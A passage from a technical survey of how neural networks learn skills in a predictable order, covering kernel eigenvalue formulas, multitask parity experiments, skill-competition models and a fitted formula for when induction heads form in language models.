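| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 | 71% |
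| z₂ | 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 50% |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 33% |
| (z₂² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 9% |

The quadratic function of the first direction comes before the linear function of the second, so the order depends on the directions a function uses as well as on its degree. This refines the common view that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that training starts with an essentially linear classifier, and the first function in the table is also linear.

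These coefficients are only for illustration, because the formula is accurate only when c(k+1)·γ₁ is much smaller than c(k). Suppose instead that c(k+1)·γ₁ is one-twentieth of c(k), and that the covariance eigenvalue of the i-th direction is proportional to (i + 6)^−1.7. The formula then predicts that the network learns the quadratic function of the first direction after the linear functions of the first 34 directions, but before the linear functions of all the others.

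Rizzi and colleagues calculated that kernel regression needs roughly d² examples to learn the quadratic part of a target if all d directions have equal variance. It needs only about d if the i-th largest covariance eigenvalue is proportional to 1/√i and the target depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. With 1,000 directions, that is about a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

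### Tests on three image collections

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. CIFAR-5m contains over five million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, here reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They used a different kernel for each collection, including the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network for ImageNet. In each case, the predicted eigenvalues and functions closely matched those found by decomposing the kernel matrix.

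The formula also predicted how the error would fall as the training set grew. When the target was a single polynomial of ImageNet images, it predicted how many examples kernel regression needed to bring the squared error down to 0.5, including the constant factors that theories of this kind often leave open. A model that assumed the data varied equally in all directions gave poor predictions.

Real labels are a mixture of many polynomials, so the mixture has to be estimated before learning can be forecast. Karkada and colleagues estimated it from 80,000 labelled images for tasks such as telling vehicles from animals. The predicted curves were accurate, but an estimate from a given number of images can only forecast training on up to about that many. A developer therefore can't use the method to predict what a much larger dataset would add. Its practical advantage is that one estimate works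 for many different kernels.

### Networks that learn their own features

Karkada and colleagues ran the most relevant test for deep learning, using ordinary networks instead of kernels. Each network had two hidden layers of 8,192 ReLU neurons each, was set up so that its features would change during training, and had to learn a single Hermite polynomial. The inputs were either 200-dimensional Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images, with a fresh batch at every step. The researchers recorded how many steps each network took to reduce its squared error to 0.1.

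The formula predicted the order well for both kinds of data. The time to learn a function was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, compared with 1/λ in the lazy regime. For the five functions in the table, this would give times in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 2.2 : 3.2 : 7.1, instead of 1 : 2 : 5 : 10 : 50. Changing the width, depth, batch size, learning rate or covariances left the exponent at about one half. Making the features change much more reduced it to about 0.4.

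For linear functions, the theory of deep linear networks explains the square root. If the target is z₁, its correlation with the input along the first direction is √γ₁, which is the singular value s. The 1/s rule therefore gives a time proportional to 1/√γ₁. For polynomials of higher degree, the square root is an experimental result. The order can therefore be predicted from the data alone, but predicting the number of steps also requires calibration.

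No network in the experiment had to learn two polynomials at once, so the results rank the difficulty of separate tasks and don't show that a single network would learn them all in the same order. Abbe and colleagues found with flat-spectrum data that learning one term can make the next one much easier, and a formula that gives each polynomial its own eigenvalue doesn't account for this.

### When the formula fails

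The formula is inaccurate for narrow kernels because high-degree terms are no longer small. In one test on Gaussian data with γ₁ = 0.83, the predictions failed once the kernel width σ fell to about 1.

Some kernels also need data that vary in many directions. Karkada and colleagues measure this with the effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which equals d if all d directions have the same variance and is about 1.4 in the example with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.2. The Gaussian kernel works even when the effective dimension is low. The Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where two images are identical, usually needs an effective dimension of about 20, and the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is especially sensitive to low values.

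Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of only about 9, so for the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, the researchers partly evened out the variances and rescaled every image to the same length. This weakens the evidence about networks trained on raw images, because the neural tangent kernel is the one that corresponds to wide networks.

The formula also becomes less accurate as the data become less Gaussian. In a comparison of four datasets, it worked best on CIFAR-10, then SVHN, then MNIST's handwritten digits, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics. It worked better on more complex images because their values along the directions of greatest variance are closer to Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues have no precise measure of how Gaussian a dataset must be, so a forecaster can't yet be sure in advance that the formula will work on a new dataset.

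### Averages and covariances before finer statistics

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) studied which statistics of the images a network relies on at each point in training, in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, always testing it on real CIFAR-10 images. The crudest imitation consisted of random images with the correct mean and covariance for each class, which look nothing like cats or ships. For about the first 50 steps, the classifier trained on these did as well as the one trained on the real images. With more realistic imitations from two kinds of generative model, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. While each match lasted, the classifier trained on real images had apparently not yet used anything that the imitation lacked.

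Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In their grafting test, they gave the images of one class the mean and covariance of another class while changing the images as little as possible. For a single pixel, this means shifting and rescaling its values. For example, a pixel might have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in truck images, and a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10 in bird images. A value of 120 in a truck image is one standard deviation above the truck mean, so it becomes 160, which is one standard deviation above the bird mean. The full method also adjusts the correlations between pixels.

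A person would usually still recognise the truck, but a network that relies on means and covariances should classify the altered image as a bird. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of such CIFAR-10 images to the grafted class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This share fell later in training, often to below 10%, as the networks came to rely on finer statistics. It fell little on simpler datasets such as MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

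The same order appears in image generation. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from random images with the same mean and covariance.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) separated the two kinds of information by describing images as sums of waves. The strengths of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, at least for textures that look much the same everywhere. The positions of the waves carry information about edges and other finer structure. Early in training, a network learning to distinguish cotton from lace did just as well when the researchers swapped the wave positions between the classes. Later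 it did worse with the positions swapped, so it had learned to use them too.

They also found that covariance can speed up the learning of other features. Learning started later when they made all the waves equally strong. It sped up again when they gave both classes the same natural, uneven wave strengths, even though these strengths no longer helped tell the classes apart.

These results are compatible with the Hermite formula, though they concern the order in which networks learn statistics of the data rather than functions. A linear function can distinguish two classes with different means, but if only their covariances differ, the classifier needs a quadratic function. Learning means before covariances therefore roughly corresponds to learning linear functions before quadratic ones. According to the formula, however, a network could learn a difference in variance along a strong direction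 before a difference in means along a weak one. Refinetti and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal such exceptions because its imitations matched all directions at once.

Researchers also don't agree on what makes a pattern simple. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that in natural data the frequent patterns happen to be ones that simple statistics can describe. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits. In their theory, a network learns the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits that describe the rule and the bits that encode its errors on all the training examples. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to encode its errors, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 bits per example.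 The network should switch from colour to shape when the training set passes 2,500 examples. Networks trained on coloured digits switched features as the theory predicted, but the theory is about dataset size and doesn't predict when a feature emerges during a training run.

### Larger models learn from smaller eigenvalues

Eigenvalues may also help explain why larger models reach a lower loss. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measured which modes of a network's neural tangent kernel were driving its learning at each moment. They divided each eigenvalue by the total to get its share, then averaged the shares, weighting each mode by how much of the current error signal lay along it. If a network has three modes with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this average is 0.7 when all the error lies along the strongest mode and 0.1 when it all lies along the weakest.

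Nikolaou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of several sizes on short stories, and on predicting the next pixel of CIFAR-5m images. The average fell by orders of magnitude during training, as expected if the models learned strong modes first. It eventually levelled off in small models but kept falling in larger ones, reaching lower values. They call this ability to learn from weak modes spectral reach. The difference between sizes remained in image models set up so that features changed equally strongly at every width.

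Unlike the spectrum in the Hermite formula, this one comes from the network's own gradients, changes as the network learns, and can't be calculated from the images before training. These changes matter, since models with learned features reached weaker modes than models with random, frozen features when only the last layer was trained. Developers can make the measurement during a run with less than twice the usual computation. But it gives one number for the whole network, without separating the modes behind it, so they can't yet use it to tell which skill comes next.

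## Many puzzles of unequal frequency, and what happens when skills interact

Covariances can't be used to rank odd-or-even puzzles, but some puzzles may appear far more often than others in a dataset that mixes many of them. In the simplest case, these frequencies are enough to predict the order in which a network learns the puzzles.

### The multitask parity problem

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of this kind called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, divided into control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the puzzle by number. The task bits are random. Each puzzle has its own fixed set of relevant task bits, and the answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

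Suppose there are three puzzles and six task bits. Puzzle 1 depends on task bits 1, 3 and 4, puzzle 2 on bits 2, 3 and 4, and puzzle 3 on bits 1, 5 and 6. The same task bits can then have different answers:

| Control bits | Task bits | Relevant bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101100 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 101100 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 101100 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The network receives the control bits, the task bits and the answer, but not the third column, so it has to learn which bits matter in each puzzle. Anyone who knows only two of the three relevant bits can only guess the answer. Each puzzle is therefore close to an ideal skill, which a network either has or lacks.

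Michaud and colleagues made the frequency of the kth most common puzzle proportional to k^−(α+1), so a larger α makes frequencies fall more steeply. With 500 puzzles and α = 0.4, a batch of 20,000 examples contained the most common puzzle about 6,900 times and the rarest about once. They used Adam to train a network with one hidden layer. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common puzzle to the rarest. The average loss fell smoothly.

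### Smooth loss curves as sums of jumps

The quantization model extends this picture to neural networks in general. It is meant to explain scaling laws, in which a network's loss falls as a power of its number of weights, its amount of data or its training time. Michaud and colleagues conjecture that networks learn discrete units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. They also conjecture that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law, as in the parity data.

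Suppose every missing skill costs the same amount of loss on each example that requires it. A network that has learned the n most common skills then has an excess loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

Σ k^−(α+1), summed over k > n, ≈ n^−α/α

With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills lowers the excess loss by about 24%, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Each later skill makes a smaller difference, so the total looks smooth.

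The number of skills the network can learn, n, depends on which resource is limited. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the total number of weights, N, and the excess loss is proportional to N^−α. If the network needs a minimum number of examples of each skill, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the size of the dataset, so the excess loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)). Training time gives the same exponent as data if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

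The parity experiment didn't fully support this last assumption. The measured learning time was proportional to p^−0.81, so a puzzle 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. As a result, the loss fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

Researchers still use the general argument. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text, arguing that repeated passes don't create new rare skills.

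### The search for such skills in language models

If the quantization model is right, a developer could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This would require a list of skills and their frequencies, which Michaud and colleagues tried to get from the Pythia models.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compares the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but more often it dropped at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, the paper calls a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it depends on many. If most predictions are polygenic, there is no single time at which a model learns to predict a typical token, even if it learns each underlying skill at a single time.

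To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted almost perfectly and computed the gradient of the loss for each. If the model uses the same internal mechanism for two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. They sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity, and many of the clusters made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued number sequences. A cluster from a separate model, trained on children's stories, consisted of commas after opening phrases such as "one day".

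Michaud and colleagues used cluster sizes to estimate how often the model uses each skill. The theory predicts, based on how Pythia's loss depends on model size, that cluster size should fall with rank to the power −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is weak support, because the same method gave about −1.1 on parity data whose true exponent was −1.4. The method also needs a trained model, so a developer can't use it to list the skills before training. Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might explain scaling more simply.

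### A learning curve for every puzzle

The model that Nam and colleagues solved gives the timing as well as the order. It represents the kth skill by a function gₖ, which is +1 or −1, depending on the parity, if the input belongs to puzzle k, and 0 if it doesn't. Two different skill functions are never nonzero on the same input, so they are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero. The model's output is

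a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + …

where aₖ and bₖ are weights that affect only skill k. If full strength is 1, the strength R = aₖbₖ follows the equation

dR/dt = 2ηpₖR(1 − R)

where η is the learning rate and pₖ the frequency of puzzle k. This is the logistic equation of the two-layer linear network, but the data enter it differently. In the linear network, the singular value sets both a mode's early growth rate and its final strength. Here every skill has the same final strength, and frequency sets only the speed. Halving a puzzle's frequency stretches its whole learning curve to twice the length.

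The emergence time is therefore proportional to 1/pₖ, and so to k^(α+1), for any threshold. With α = 0.6, the second skill takes about 3 times as long to emerge as the first, the fifth about 13 times and the tenth about 40 times.

The order is harder to predict among the rarer skills. The hundredth skill takes only 1.6% longer to learn than the ninety-ninth, so a small difference in their initial strengths could swap their order. Neighbouring transitions also overlap more. The first skill passes 95% of full strength before the second passes 5% if both start below about 0.3%. The fourth and fifth skills would have to start below about 0.000006% to be separated in the same way.

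### Calibration on a single puzzle

Nam and colleagues fitted three constants on networks that learned a single puzzle: the slowdown factor of 22 for training time, one constant for the amount of data, and one for network size. They then predicted how networks would learn five puzzles with α = 0.6.

For data, the constant was 800, the number of examples of a puzzle needed to master it. With d examples, where d is less than 800, the predicted final strength is 1 − √(1 − d/800), so 400 examples should give a strength of only 0.29. The most common of the five puzzles makes up about 59% of the data and the rarest about 4.5%. A network should therefore need about 1,350 examples in total to master the most common puzzle and about 17,700 to master the rarest.

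For network size, the constant was four hidden neurons per puzzle, assigned to the most common puzzles first. A network with ten hidden neurons should therefore learn the two most common puzzles fully and the third to half strength.

In each case, the single constant was enough to predict roughly when the later skills would emerge. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five puzzles with α = 0.9. As predicted, the time the kth skill took to emerge was proportional to k^1.9, so the fifth skill took about 21 times as long as the first.

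The details of the curves differed from the predictions:

- Over time, skills emerged about when predicted but took longer to reach full strength. A real network uses several neurons for each puzzle, and some of them learn slowly. The forecast is therefore more accurate for a low threshold than for a high one.
- As the dataset grew, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted. A few examples of a rare puzzle contributed almost nothing, perhaps because the network treated them as noise in the more common puzzles.
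- As the network grew, results varied widely between runs, because some networks spent neurons on a rare puzzle before a common one.

The calibration also works only if the puzzles are equally hard. The constants from one puzzle could apply to the rest because every puzzle used three relevant bits, but they would not apply to a puzzle with five.

### Puzzles that compete for the same weights

Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with Adam learns a rare puzzle only after it has learned a common one. They call this pattern the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the one before.

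In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of weights, and the skill level s is the distance the network has moved along it, from 0 to 1. The loss is the sum of p(1 − s)² over all skills. Even when the directions are at right angles, so that progress on one skill doesn't change the level of another, the optimiser may make the skills interact. Under plain gradient descent, the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p. Under the simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, the rarer of two skills takes about twice as long as the more common one, however rare it is. The results for full Adam fall between these two.

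The Resource model drops the weights and treats learning as the division of a fixed budget. If u = 1 − s is the part of a skill still to be learned, then

duᵢ/dt = −ηpᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where η is now an effective learning rate. Each skill's share depends on its frequency and on how much of it remains. N₀ stands for effort wasted on noise and has to be fitted. Suppose one of two skills is ten times as common as the other and nothing is wasted. The common skill gets 91% of the budget at the start, but only 56% by the time it is 90% learned. The rare skill reaches 90% about 1.7 times as late as the common one. If it were 100 times rarer, it would reach 90% only about 2.1 times as late.

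The Domino model is the extreme case, in which none of the budget is wasted and every skill is far more common than the next. The whole budget goes to one skill at a time, and each skill takes the same time t₀, so the nth skill is complete at time nt₀.

The table applies these rules to ten skills with α = 0.6. It shows when each skill is learned relative to the first, using a 90% threshold for the Resource model.

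| Skill | Independent learning (1/p) | Domino model | Resource model, no waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3.0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5th | 13 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10th | 40 | 10 | 3.8 |

The order is the same in every column, but the predicted wait for the tenth skill differs by a factor of ten. The Domino model's assumption doesn't hold here, since the second skill is a third as common as the first. In the Resource model, the first skill also shares the budget with nine others, which delays it and narrows the gaps.

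Waste widens the gaps again because it adds about 2.3N₀/(ηpₖ) to the time skill k takes to reach 90%. When waste is large, learning times return to being nearly proportional to 1/p. Liu and colleagues found that N₀ rose with the learning rate and with gradient noise, but stayed the same when they changed the number of skills or their frequencies. A developer might therefore be able to make a calibrated forecast by fitting N₀ on one data mixture and reusing it for another.

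Competition under Adam is a likely reason Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.81 instead of −1. Liu and colleagues argue that the 1/p rule makes sense only for plain gradient descent. In their tests on 500 parity puzzles, changing Adam's settings changed how fast the average loss fell.

Another of their experiments suggests that skills compete because they share weights. A network had to output the squares of two numbers, x and y, but y was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, learning to square y took at least twice as long as learning to square x. When the researchers split the network into two separate halves, one for each number, the two times were about equal in most runs.

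Large models may have more skills to learn than independent directions in which to store them. In the Geometry model, the directions then overlap, so progress on one skill can help or harm another. With 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, some skills improved and then declined, and others ended up worse than random guessing. Frequency alone can't predict these outcomes, because they also depend on how a skill's direction overlaps with those of more common skills.

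### Equally common puzzles of different sizes

Frequency predicts learning time imperfectly, even among equally hard puzzles. Minniti and colleagues repeated their 64-puzzle experiment with new initial weights and with new assignments of frequencies to puzzles. The correlation between frequency and learning time ranged from −0.63 to −0.77, somewhat weaker than the −0.80 of the original run.

If two puzzles are equally common, frequency gives no order at all, but their size can. Liu and colleagues trained a network on 32 input bits to give three answers for every input:

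y₁ = parity of bits 1 and 2

y₂ = parity of bits 3 and 4

y₃ = parity of bits 1, 2, 3 and 4

The network learned the two small parities first and began making rapid progress on the larger one just afterward. There are 496 ways to choose two bits out of 32 and 35,960 ways to choose four, and the gradient for a larger parity is much weaker at the start.

The smaller puzzles also helped the network learn the larger one, since y₃ is the parity of y₁ and y₂. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues replaced y₃ with the parity of bits 5, 6, 7 and 8, a puzzle of the same size that shares no bits with the other two. The network learned it much later. The leap measure of Abbe and colleagues suggests the same result, although it applies to a single target. Once a network has found bits 1 to 4, y₃ requires no new inputs, while the unrelated puzzle requires four at once.

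To reproduce the delay in the Resource model, Liu and colleagues had to give the unrelated puzzle a weight of 0.0045, compared with 1 for each small puzzle, even though all three were equally common. That weight matched only the first 2,000 steps, after which they had to raise it to 0.08 because the gradient for a parity grows once the network gets close to a solution. Difficulty can therefore act like a large reduction in frequency, but no single conversion factor works throughout training.

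Under the κ/p rule of Minniti and colleagues, a network learns the more common of two skills first unless that skill exceeds the other by a larger factor in difficulty than in frequency. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own single bit with a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. In the task they examined most closely, the network learned the single bit by step 750 and the shared parity only by step 12,550, even though eight tasks needed the parity and only one needed the bit. The task improved in two separate jumps, and between them its loss stayed near half a bit, the level expected from knowing only one of the two parts.

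### Prerequisites and direct routes

A strict prerequisite overrides frequency. Liu and colleagues simulated three skills in the Resource model, where the second could start only after the first, and the third only after the second. The third was the most common and the first the rarest, but the simulation still learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. In larger networks of dependencies, when a skill needed only one of two earlier skills instead of both, a skill at the end of the chain no longer had to finish last.

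A real network may be able to avoid a prerequisite by learning the harder skill directly, as in the parent-and-child experiment by Minniti and colleagues. The full counts show how the order shifted with frequency:

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Children learned first, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 73 |

Here the parent made the child easier to learn but wasn't essential. The same was true in a deeper tree of 60 puzzles. Learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, with an exponent of −0.98, and each extra level in the tree added only about 14% to it. To predict the order from a diagram of dependencies, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether the network can learn the later skill without the earlier one, and how hard that is.

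*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) builds dependencies into the parity problem in a different way. It combines simple puzzles into more complex ones, to imitate how people learn simpler ideas first.

Outside parity problems, even identifying the skills is difficult. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer on 300 examples of turning digits into English number names, such as 123 into "one hundred twenty three". They used its gradients during training to separate what it learned into 22 units. Units learned later tended to apply to fewer examples and to involve changes in more parts of the network, as the κ/p rule predicts. But both quantities came from the completed run, so the rule explained the order only in hindsight. Liu and colleagues give no method for dividing a real dataset into skills, and their models assume that each example belongs to only one skill.

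## Induction heads, whose onset follows a simple formula

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of skills, as parity problems do. But researchers have found that language models learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, a skill that can be defined and measured almost as precisely as those in a puzzle. Models learn it abruptly, early in training, and a formula with three fitted numbers roughly predicts when.

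### What an induction head does

An induction head is an attention head that makes a model more likely to predict token B after token A if the pair A B appeared earlier in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" a more likely next word. It does this even for random tokens, so it can't be relying on pairs that the model memorised in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers together produce this ability. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" also holds the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer finds that position and copies "sat" to the output. An ordinary one-layer model never develops induction heads, because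 the second step needs the result of the first.

These heads matter because of in-context learning, a model's ability to use the text it is given without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, the drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window of training.

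In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token, one-layer models learned from context too, and deeper ones did so earlier in training. For their largest models, with up to 13 billion weights, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the ability appear together.

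Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, 2026) offer an explanation for the abruptness. They analysed only the first step, in a one-layer network that had to output the token before each position. With softmax attention, the favoured solution jumped from attending to all tokens equally to attending to the previous token once the training set passed about 300 sequences. With linear attention, the same pattern appeared gradually.

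*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) builds on earlier findings about which data produce in-context learning. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers learned more from examples in their input when the training data were bursty, meaning that similar items came in clusters. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studied transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted symbols by how often each had appeared in the sequence, and finally, after a rapid transition, by which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Neither study predicted when induction heads would form in an ordinary language model.

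### A formula for the onset

Aoyama and colleagues trained 32 models with 50, 125 or 350 million weights, each on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each training step) from 4 to 512 and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They also analysed six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

To detect induction heads, they gave each checkpoint a sequence of random tokens, usually 50, twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its occurrence in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the best head's score over time, covering the initial flat stretch, the rise and the levelling off. The onset is the point where the first two lines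 meet.

Three models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. For the other 35, the number of tokens at the onset was approximately

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Each step uses B × C tokens, so the number of steps is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore makes induction heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them form after 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens. The formula's forecasts are calibrated with constants from earlier runs.

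The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because a token count is the number of steps multiplied by B × C, and B × C alone varied by a factor of thousands. Predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit is a harder test. Across five such tests, the formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variance.

Aoyama and colleagues also ran six of the settings with three seeds each. The results were similar across seeds, with standard deviations between about 2% and 16%. The table compares the typical onset with the formula's prediction, calculated using unrounded coefficients.

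| Batch size B | Context size C | Formula (steps) | Measured (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 |

The formula's errors reach almost 40%, even though these settings were part of the original fit. It predicts 40% fewer steps when the batch size rises from 128 to 512, but the actual reduction was 16%. For an increase in context length from 1,024 to 2,048, it predicts 35% fewer steps, but the reduction was 11%. The benefit of adding tokens to each step seems to shrink as steps get larger, which a formula with fixed exponents can't capture.

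An earlier onset doesn't always mean a better model overall. With training fixed at a billion tokens, larger batches kept making the onset earlier, but they lowered the final loss only up to a batch size of 64 and raised it after that.

### Model size

Adding model size to the formula made no significant difference, but the fit is loose enough that a model ten times larger might need anywhere from 26% fewer to 33% more steps to form induction heads.

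Baherwani and colleagues found, in contrast, that larger Pythia models learned to repeat a sequence earlier on average. Their test required the model to rank the correct token first, while the prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. A small model could plausibly have the heads for some time before it can use them well enough to pass the test.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a similar result for a harder skill, inferring the right label from labelled examples in the text. The Pythia model with 70 million weights never learned it. The one with 160 million took about 12,400 steps, and those with 410 million and 1 billion took fewer than 4,000. So model size can have a large effect on the skills that depend on induction heads, even if it has little effect on when the heads form.

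### Where the formula is too early

Pythia used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the formula puts the onset at about 0.82 billion tokens, or roughly 390 steps. Howe measured five Pythia models at their public checkpoints. At 1.07 billion tokens the best induction score was 0.019, and at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion, it was 0.93. The predicted onset is therefore too early by at least a fifth and possibly by more than half.

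Rounding explains little of this, since the unrounded coefficients give 0.86 billion. The definition of onset matters more. Aoyama and colleagues place it at the start of the rise, probably close to 1.07 billion tokens, while Dong places it later, where the score passes 0.5. The forecast also depends on the skill measured. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to how often the model correctly continued a repeated sequence, it gave about 0.95 billion tokens for Pythia, compared with 0.68 billion when they used the average rank of the correct token. All these forecasts are too early, even though every fit included data from Pythia models.

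The formula's error is larger for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which trained on about a million tokens per step with a context of 8,192 tokens, four times longer than any used to fit the formula. The formula puts onset at about 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues describe a general window of 2.5 to 5 billion, though Aoyama and colleagues cite that range as 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate was also still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the formula doesn't include learning rate because Aoyama and colleagues used the same one for all the models they trained.

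Past some length, longer contexts may delay the onset. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that reads a list of random items with labels and has to give the label of one item. They proved that when training adjusts only the three numbers that form the induction head, the time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the list makes learning take about four times as long.

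The two results differ because a longer context affects the two tasks differently. In ordinary text, it brings more tokens and more repeated pairs into each step, which helps the heads form. In the labelling task, the model is scored on one answer however long the list is, so extra items only make the right one harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits in ordinary text level off, and that the difficulty of finding the right token may then outweigh them. They saw signs of a later onset at their longest contexts but didn't establish the cause.

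The formula also assumes that training starts from random weights. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that a model trained from random weights formed induction heads between about 15 and 30 million words into training, while models that started with weights from an earlier model trained on English formed them sooner.

### Repetition determines whether the heads form

B and C affect when induction heads form, but whether they form at all and how strong they become depend mainly on how often pairs of words repeat in the data.

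Aoyama and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping B and C fixed and selecting passages of web text with or without repeated pairs. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the score rise more steeply (ρ = 0.93) but had no significant effect on the onset (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). They tested few settings, so a moderate effect on the onset remains possible.

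Repetition also explains why very short contexts failed. Over 95% of web text passages of 16 tokens or fewer had no repeated pair. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

To find the boundary, Aoyama and colleagues defined two data statistics. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Take this ten-word passage:

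red fox saw one grey owl red fox grey owl

Four of the ten words are repeats (the second "red", "fox", "grey" and "owl"), so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same word as before ("red" by "fox" and "grey" by "owl"), so the reliability is 0.5.

They then generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages while controlling both numbers, and trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens, one for each combination. A fitted curve describes where the best head reaches a score of 0.5:

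reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency, since halving the frequency raises the reliability needed by only about 30%. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the values swapped, because both products are 0.09. Induction heads formed in the first case but not in the second, where a model gains little from copying because the copied token is usually wrong.

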